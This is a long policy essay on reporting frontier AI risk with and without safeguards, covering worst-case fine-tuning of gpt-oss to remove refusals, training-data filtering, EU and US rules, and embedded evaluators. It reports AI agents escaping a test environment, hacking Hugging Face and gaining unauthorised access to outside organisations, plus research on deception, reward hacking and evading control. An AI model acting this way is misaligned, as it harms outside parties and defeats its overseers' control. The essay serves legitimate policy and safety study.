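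### Testing the worst version of an open model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and measured the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Other developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

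The researchers first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They trained versions further on biology using a web browser, and on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

An "after" score can mean little for an open model, as one biology test shows. The test consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. The model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version scored higher than the experts. A report with only the zero score would have made the model look harmless, although anyone with enough skill could have downloaded it and altered it in the same way.

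Overall, though, the altered model was not exceptional for its time. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, lower on the others, and about the same on a set of outside tests by SecureBio. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, since the original model had never refused those tasks. No version could complete the more realistic network attacks without hints.

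OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

The study is a good model for what developers of open weights could disclose, because it measures the product attackers could have rather than the one the developer intends. But its results are only a minimum for the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try to restore the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not give rival open models the same extra training, an omission that would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than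 it was. OpenAI also ran the tests itself while wanting to release the model.

OpenAI gave considerable weight to marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so its release seemed to add little. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail over a series of releases. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, none would look decisive, but together they would raise it by 63%, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new kinds of safeguards.

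A developer can also release a model in stages, which lets it stop at any point before it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, describe how the company did this with GLM-5.3 because the model could help both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Their proposed framework would have developers release weights without restrictions only if the residual risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that people have maliciously retrained.

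### Safeguards that survive further training

The most promising safeguard for open weights is to filter the training data, because a user can quickly train away a refusal but has to teach the model anything it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. An automatic search flagged documents containing suspicious terms. One version of the filter then used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents, while the stricter version removed them all, about 8% to 9% of the training documents. Neither version damaged the models' unrelated abilities.

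The researchers then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model's main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but the attacker's 300 million tokens of training would be about 0.05% of the 550 billion that the researchers used to train each model. Collecting that much relevant text might be harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone supplied, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of retraining and supplied documents.

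Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. When Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without this cut, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general abilities. A developer that reports only that it "filtered" the training data therefore tells readers very little about the effect.

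Later studies have tried to make filtering more precise or more durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, from January 2026, tests removing single tokens instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. It reports that, in models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo this filtering as to undo a leading form of unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained a model to become worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. To bring a model with one billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

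It is unclear how these results will carry over to frontier models, which are far larger. In the token-filtering study, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computing to recover the missing knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that recovery took more computing as model size increased, in specialised biological models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because the total computing needed for recovery can rise while falling as a share of the computing used in original training. In October 2026, UK AISI described filtering in protein models as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

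Safeguards are also hard to compare, because researchers attack them in different ways and measure different things. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running a common set of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists realistic tests of tampering among the field's unsolved problems.

A common test would let the developer of an open-weight model report a meaningful "after" result. The result would show how much data, computing and skill someone needed to restore a missing ability, much as laboratories record the effort it takes to overcome an opioid tablet's abuse deterrents.

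### Evidence from real attacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which includes evidence on how attackers get hold of AI models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that it attributed attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, which they combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

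Safeguards on closed models do not apply to someone who runs an open model, so their coverage in the formula is zero for that person, however well they perform in tests. Buying access to a closed model through a reseller bypasses only some of its safeguards. The model's refusals and the classifiers still apply to each request, but the developer can see only the reseller's account. Checks on the customer's identity therefore fail, and after a ban the buyer may switch to another reseller. Tests that put harmful requests to a model would not detect this weakness.

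The NCSC's account also contains some evidence that the added harm is limited so far. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But cheaper attacks can do more damage in total even if each one uses familiar methods, and the developers' safeguards cannot prevent attacks that run on open models. To estimate how much harm the safeguards on closed models prevent, someone would have to count attacks by the type of model and access the attackers used.

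## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and who sees the evidence?

Someone has to decide whether to release a model, even though nobody can count the harm its safeguards will prevent. A company can't sell a medicine until a regulator agrees that the benefits outweigh the risks. The developer of a frontier model usually makes the decision itself. It may have to explain its decision to a public authority in the EU and to the public in California, but it doesn't need approval from either.

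### The comparison in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm such as a chemical attack or a loss of human control over a model. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers these risks, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory writes a Framework, which is its general safety policy, and a Model Report on each model. It sends both to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

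In the Model Report, the developer must compare systemic risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited" (Measure 7.3). The wording in the Code's second draft was plainer, calling for a comparison with and without mitigations. The final wording is harder to interpret because testers can fully elicit a model with its safeguards on, or switch the safeguards off and still miss much of what the model can do.

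| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test | Shows how the model treats plainly worded requests | May miss dangerous abilities |
| Full elicitation | Shows what a skilled attacker can get past the safeguards | Comes closest to measuring the unmitigated risk |

A developer needs the result in the bottom right cell for a proper "before" figure. The second draft's wording would have allowed a quick test with the safeguards off. The final wording rules that out, but a developer might claim that testing the protected model harder satisfies it.

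Appendix 3.2 of the Code explains elicitation but never mentions testing without safeguards. Developers must minimise the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deliberately underperforms, for example by using better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. If those people can download the weights, they can train away the refusals, so the developer must do the same when testing. If they can reach the model only through a monitored API, the appendix by itself seems to require less.

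Other passages in the Code remove most of the doubt, because together they imply testing without safeguards. In the glossary, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough engineering support to deal with refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. But the Code mentions a helpful-only model only "if it exists", so a developer that has never made one could argue that it doesn't have to make one.

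The developer can also make the comparison in words rather than numbers. It must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but Measure 3.4 allows estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". In its Model Report, the developer could therefore state that safeguards reduce a risk from critical to moderate without indicating whether they prevent half of the expected harm or 99% of it. The EMA's template for risk management plans has the same weakness.

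The requirements for testing safeguards are stronger. The more a developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning (Appendix 3.3). The developer must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective.

After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). An evaluator with both could run the same test on each and publish both results, which companies seldom do. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, it sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and may let fewer of them use the less protected version. It also doesn't have to provide this access for a model it considers at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

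### Who sets the limit

Signatories to the Code may release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable under criteria they write themselves. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached (Measure 4.1). They must justify these criteria, but the Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster.

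Developers must add a safety margin in case testers missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves after the assessment, or people get around or turn off its safeguards.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model helps cause a disaster. If the chance without safeguards is 2%, the safeguards have to remove 95% of the risk. If the chance could be as high as 4% because testers may have missed something, the safeguards have to remove 97.5%.

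This margin covers missed abilities but not a complete failure of the safeguards. Let U be the yearly risk without safeguards, m the share of it that working safeguards remove, and p the share of the time that the safeguards are off or publicly broken. Then

residual risk = U × [p + (1 − p) × (1 − m)]

If U is 2%, m is 97.5% and p is 5%, the residual risk is about 0.15%, which is over the limit of 0.1%. Even perfect safeguards would only just meet the limit, because the model would still run without them 5% of the time, and that alone produces a risk of 0.1%. If the developer found and repaired failures fast enough to reduce p to 0.5%, the residual risk would be about 0.06%. A developer that hosts its model can therefore meet the limit partly by finding and repairing failures quickly, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

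In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, looked for this kind of reasoning in twelve companies' safety policies. They think a company should first state the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate, then pair each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold. When a model reaches a risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the paired threshold, and the company should show why this keeps the residual risk below its stated tolerance. The company should also commit to pausing development or deployment if the safeguards fall short, until they are good enough.

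In the example above, the tolerance is 0.1%, the risk threshold might be the test score that corresponds to a 2% risk, and the safeguard threshold is a 95% reduction before any margin. An outsider who knew all three could check whether the company had kept its word. If the company doesn't state a tolerance, outsiders can only infer how much risk it accepts from the safeguards it chooses.

The twelve policies scored poorly on the researchers' 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and many important commitments had qualifiers such as "as appropriate". A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without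 new research.

These scores measure what the documents promised in 2025, and a company could behave better or worse than its policy. The researchers also took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents. Scoring a policy against that standard involves judgement.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines the High level of ability but not how good the safeguards must be once a model reaches that level. An outsider can use the definition to argue about whether a model has reached High, but has no comparable standard for judging the safeguards.

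### Criteria that depend on competitors

Stelling and colleagues also criticise companies that measure risk relative to their competitors. In the same framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any change publicly.

A clause like this is defensible. If a rival already offers the same dangerous ability without safeguards, a careful company may prevent little harm by withholding its model, and its customers lose the model's benefits. The company may also lose business to the rival.

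But if every company reasons this way, standards can fall without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable. One company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's release, and a third cites both to justify relaxing its own. Each company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and has a commercial interest in finding them weak. The FDA can avoid this by imposing the same programme on a whole class of drugs, as it did with fast-acting fentanyl, so that no manufacturer gains by being less careful.

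Anthropic moved further towards a relative standard in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it committed to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, although the second version said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. The new version dropped the unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The 34% score is for the older policy, not the current one.

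Anthropic's Risk Reports partly make up for this loss by giving absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so readers can see when a reassuring rating depends on the comparison with other companies. But a published rating doesn't oblige the company to stop if the absolute risk is too high.

### When the decision goes out of date

Under the EU Code, a developer must give its reasons for accepting the risk and describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). If it relies on classifiers, these conditions might include theft of the model's weights, a public jailbreak that works on most forbidden questions, or the discovery that the classifiers were not checking some conversations. Naming the conditions before release makes it harder for the developer to dismiss them if they occur.

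If one of the conditions occurs, the developer should update its Model Report (Measure 7.6). Other grounds for an update include serious incidents, material changes in the model's abilities or use, and better test methods. None of the listed examples expressly mentions a safeguard that has stopped working. The general category of assessments that turn out to be materially inaccurate would probably cover it, but a developer would have less room to argue against updating the report if it had named the failure as a condition in advance.

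If a deliberate change to a model calls for an update, the developer must finish the update before it puts the changed model on the market. It has a "reasonable" time to finish other updates. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. At that pace, new releases may prompt more reports than the six-month rule does.

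### What the EU can do about a bad decision

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them (Measure 7.7). They can submit the full report up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim report with the main justification and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. Officials may therefore not see the full evidence until after people have begun using the model.

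On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

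So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

Two incidents that summer made enforcement more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission then sent questions that required the companies to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain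 what they had changed (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These questions concern containment and monitoring, so they don't show how strictly the AI Office will enforce the comparison in Measure 7.3. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office may have little authority over helpful-only models during development, which is when companies mostly use them.

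The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit. In November, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims, such as those about test results.

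### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and review whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set the probability at which the risk of such an incident becomes unacceptable.

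SB 53 covers both dangerous abilities and safeguards, but it doesn't require separate risk estimates before and after safeguards are applied. A developer could therefore publish one overall conclusion without saying how much it depends on the safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can defend itself against a claimed violation much more easily than one that commits to a 95% reduction in risk.

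The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. The amended law covers transparency and incident reporting and is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it doesn't require developers to compare a model's safety before and after safeguards.

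### The medicines regulator's advantage

| | Medicine in the EU or US | Frontier model in the EU | Frontier model in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether the risk is acceptable? | The regulator, for each drug | The developer, using its own criteria | The developer, using its own criteria |
| What happens before release? | The regulator approves the drug, refuses it or attaches conditions | A developer that signed the Code reports to the AI Office | The developer publishes its framework and a report on the model |
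| What can the authorities do afterwards? | Add conditions, suspend the drug or withdraw it | Demand safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer | Seek fines for breaking the law or the developer's own framework |

Medicines regulators are often no more precise than AI companies about how much risk they accept. The European committee that reviewed hydroxyethyl starch never said how much incorrect use it would tolerate, and the FDA brought natalizumab back without being able to quantify its risk reliably. Regulators do have the advantage that the people who judge the risk don't profit from sales.

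Medicines regulators can also make the company prove its case, as European regulators did when they suspended starch until its manufacturers could justify its return. With an AI model, the developer makes its own case for release, and officials who disagree have to intervene. That takes time, and people may already be using the model in the meantime.

### What the public should see

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to include the comparison from Measure 7.3. A developer could therefore give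 the AI Office both results and tell the public only that the remaining risk is acceptable.

There are good reasons not to publish everything. Attackers can learn from the "before" results which models are worth breaking into or stealing, and detailed "after" results can help them get past the safeguards. If a report showed that a filter caught 99% of dangerous requests in one area of biology and 60% in another, attackers would know to start with the second.

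One proposal is to give governments the full report and the public a summary. The EU Code already works roughly this way. In California, developers can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Similarly, the FDA published the results of its tampering tests on Opana ER but not the methods.

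A reasonable division for AI models might be:

| Evidence | Public summary | Full report to government |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without safeguards | Overall results, human scores for comparison, and which safeguards were off | Tasks, sample answers, and the methods that drew out dangerous abilities |
| Tests of safeguards | Success rates, dates, and the testers' skill and hours | Working attacks and the topics on which the safeguards are weakest |
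| Coverage | Share of use without each safeguard, once the developer has closed any gap | Gaps that are still open, and who could exploit them |
| Decision to release | Risk limit, safety margin, and conditions that would change the decision | Detailed calculations and internal disagreements |

Much of the first column would be safe to publish, though the methods would be more dangerous to release. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish many results from tests without safeguards, and no reader could learn from them how to build a weapon.

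A small government unit reviewing confidential reports may miss mistakes that outside experts could have corrected. Secrecy is most useful while a weakness can still be fixed. A developer that hosts its model can fix a bypass and then publish an account of it. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix existing copies, so the reason for secrecy may last longer. But secrecy also achieves less, because attackers can study their own copies for as long as they like.

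Companies may also withhold evidence to protect their business rather than to prevent attacks. That can be legitimate, but if a report doesn't say which reason applies, the public can't tell whether publishing a missing result would have helped attackers or competitors.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors can see more than the public can and can report independently, which might make a confidential tier easier to trust.

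Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company operates, including whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. For example, a test of the final model would not reveal that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not check contractor conversations for 11 months. An evaluator embedded in the company could ask where the classifiers were running and check the answer.

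On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all its safety evidence because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

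METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first major test of this arrangement, three weeks later. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

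Readers of that report know what METR concluded and roughly how much evidence is missing, which is much better than an unexplained gap. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment was also about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, so it doesn't show how well the same approach would work for a report on safeguards. Evidence about a jailbreak might be less useful to competitors and more useful to attackers than evidence about research speed.

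In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of these projects mainly study how models behave rather than how people misuse them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Such projects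 could reveal flaws in how a company tests its models, but they wouldn't by themselves compare the risk of bioweapons or cyberattacks before and after safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

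The AI Office is now considering what rules such assessments might need. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027. It asks what access assessors should have, on what grounds a company might redact or delay their findings, and whether reports should say what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for the right to disclose redactions. If the AI Office made that right standard, a company could still keep some evidence secret, but assessors could tell readers that it had done so.

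## Which parts of the medicines model carry over to frontier models?

Medicines regulators can make a company produce evidence, and they can stop it from selling its product. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want a public authority to have both powers over AI developers. Two-stage disclosure, in which a developer reports a model's risk with and without its safeguards, needs only the power to require evidence, not the power to block a release. A sound argument against licensing may therefore not apply to disclosure.

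### Why drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The two parts reinforce each other. The regulator probably sets a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm tests more. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well, because they earn most from their newest products and so will soon need the regulator's approval again.

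The medicines model works because regulators can identify a drug and the company behind it, can see that tests are taking place, and know where to look for most harms. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions.

One problem is defining the product. A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but further training can change how a model behaves, and software that gives it new tools can change its risks without altering the model itself. It is unclear which of these changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Evidence is also harder to combine. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, while incident reports about 20 modified versions of a model may describe 20 different products. Unreleased models also pose a risk because someone could steal and use them, whereas a drug that fails in development is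 usually harmless once it is shelved.

A licensing law must specify which changes need permission. Disclosure depends less on defining those changes exactly, because a developer can state which version, tools and safeguards each result describes, and add a new result when one of them changes. But this works only while the developer controls the product. A report on an open-weight model describes the version people download, which they may modify before use.

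Carpenter and Ezell also worry about deep uncertainty. Sometimes people can list the possible harms but can't put probabilities on them, and some AI harms may not be on anyone's list. Drug regulators have a long list of known dangers, such as liver damage, with established ways to measure each. AI red teams mostly test scenarios someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

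This objection also weakens the case for disclosure. If nobody thought to test for a harm, it will be missing from both the "before" and "after" results, and a pair of precise-looking figures could hide the gap. But disclosure has the advantage that a developer can limit its claim to, say, help with known biological weapons, whereas a licensing authority must approve or reject the whole model, including the risks that nobody has thought of.

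The third difficulty is that harm can spread far beyond the user and across borders. Strict approval in one country achieves little if a developer elsewhere releases a similar model, so Carpenter and Ezell think countries would need to align their rules much more closely than they do for drugs. Disclosure needs less agreement between countries, since a report on one model can be accurate whatever other countries do. But disclosure doesn't cover models whose developers publish no report, and a complete report has to count harm to people who never used the model.

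Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. They see enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles, and both could ease.

### The cost of waiting

Other critics think an "FDA for AI" would be harmful even if it were feasible. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had said that the government was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The critics argue that caution also kills people. Their main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after Europeans. They cite estimates that the delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when a drug they approved hurts someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for one, so they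 tend to be too cautious. Delaying a general-purpose model could slow progress in medicine, cybersecurity and many other areas at once.

The critics contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often stays current. This comparison exaggerates the FDA's part in the delay, because those years start with the drug's discovery and include research the company would have to do anyway. Still, even a three-month review would take up a large part of a model's useful life.

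The table shows how far the critics' objections apply to each kind of rule.

| Objection | Licensing | Two-stage disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| People lose benefits while they wait | Strong, because nobody can use the model until the regulator decides | Weak if the developer reports at release, since it runs most of the tests anyway |
| A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to prove it safe | Strong, because the regulator must judge the whole model | Weaker for risk, which the developer can report threat by threat, but still a problem for measuring benefit |
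| Large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones can't | Strong | Applies in part, though a law can limit the duty to the most capable models |
| Requiring approval for tools that generate speech may violate the US Constitution | Serious, and a matter for the courts | Weaker, because nobody blocks the release, though a company might object to compulsory publication |

The critics themselves support voluntary testing, common standards and information sharing. They also want any safety evaluation to count the benefits people lose through delay, which is reasonable to ask of a two-stage report.

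The US government has since ruled out licensing, according to the administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, July 2026). Instead, an executive order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most powerful models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026).

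This arrangement also discloses little to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the assessment is voluntary and uses a classified benchmark of what models can do in cybersecurity. The assessment is therefore closest to a secret "before" result. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models instead, while the government keeps the final decision.

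### What AI regulators can keep

US drug regulators gained the power to veto new medicines gradually. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not review most of them before sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Over that time, regulators learned from advances in pharmacology and statistics, and from crises. Carpenter and Ezell think that AI regulators could likewise learn from lighter rules, such as compulsory registration, reporting of test results and systems for collecting incidents. They add that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent them.

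The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a stronger case for learning from the agency, although it takes no position on whether AI needs its own regulator. It argues that the FDA is valuable as a producer of knowledge. The drug industry was once about as opaque as the AI industry is now, and companies investigated how their products worked because they could not sell them otherwise. Doctors and insurers can use the resulting evidence to reject a drug even after the FDA approves it. A two-stage report could serve AI developers' business customers and insurers in the same way.

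The Institute thinks FDA-style tests suit particular applications of AI better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A regulator can check whether a tool for reading X-rays works, but nobody can test every use of a frontier model in advance. For general-purpose models, it suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and requiring at least clear documentation.

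Both accounts raise a problem for disclosure without licensing. Drug companies produce evidence because the regulator controls access to the market, and the FDA's influence falls sharply once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI developers might be just as slow to deliver the evidence they promise, and the AI Now Institute notes that large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary business expense. A disclosure rule therefore needs a penalty that companies would notice, such as the EU's power to restrict a model.

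### The missing benefit side

Regulators weigh a drug's residual risk against a benefit that the company has measured, usually in the same kind of patient who will bear the risk. Natalizumab's trials, for example, showed both how much disability the drug prevented and how many patients developed the brain infection PML. AI developers publish many scores for what a model can do, but they seldom measure how much it benefits anyone. The AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on harm and neglected benefit. Red-teaming can't measure benefit, because red teams look for failures.

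Before a drug trial, the company and the FDA agree on an end point, the outcome that will show whether the drug works. No single end point would do for a general-purpose model, but a developer could pick the uses it relies on to justify the release and measure their benefit with the same kind of uplift study it uses for misuse. For example, if a developer argues that its model will help people defend computer networks, it could give the model to half of a group of security teams and count how many more flaws they fix than the other half.

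The developer also has to use the same baseline for risk and benefit. If it compares marginal risk (the risk its model adds to that of existing ones) with the model's total benefit, including what an older model could do equally well, the balance will look better than it is. It should compare marginal risk with marginal benefit, or total risk with total benefit.

Even if the figures are accurate, the risk may be unfair to the people who bear it. A patient who takes natalizumab accepts a risk in return for a benefit to herself. When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients there may have gained nothing from the model and never agreed to the risk. The AI Now Institute makes the related point that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who have no say in the matter.

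Some drugs also endanger people other than the patient. Thalidomide can harm an unborn child, who can't consent, so regulators did not leave the decision to the patient. Harm to people other than the user is also central to concerns about AI misuse, so a two-stage report should state who benefits from the model and who bears the remaining risk.

Safeguards also reduce the benefit when they block legitimate work:

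benefit kept = benefit without safeguards × (1 − share of the benefit that safeguards block)

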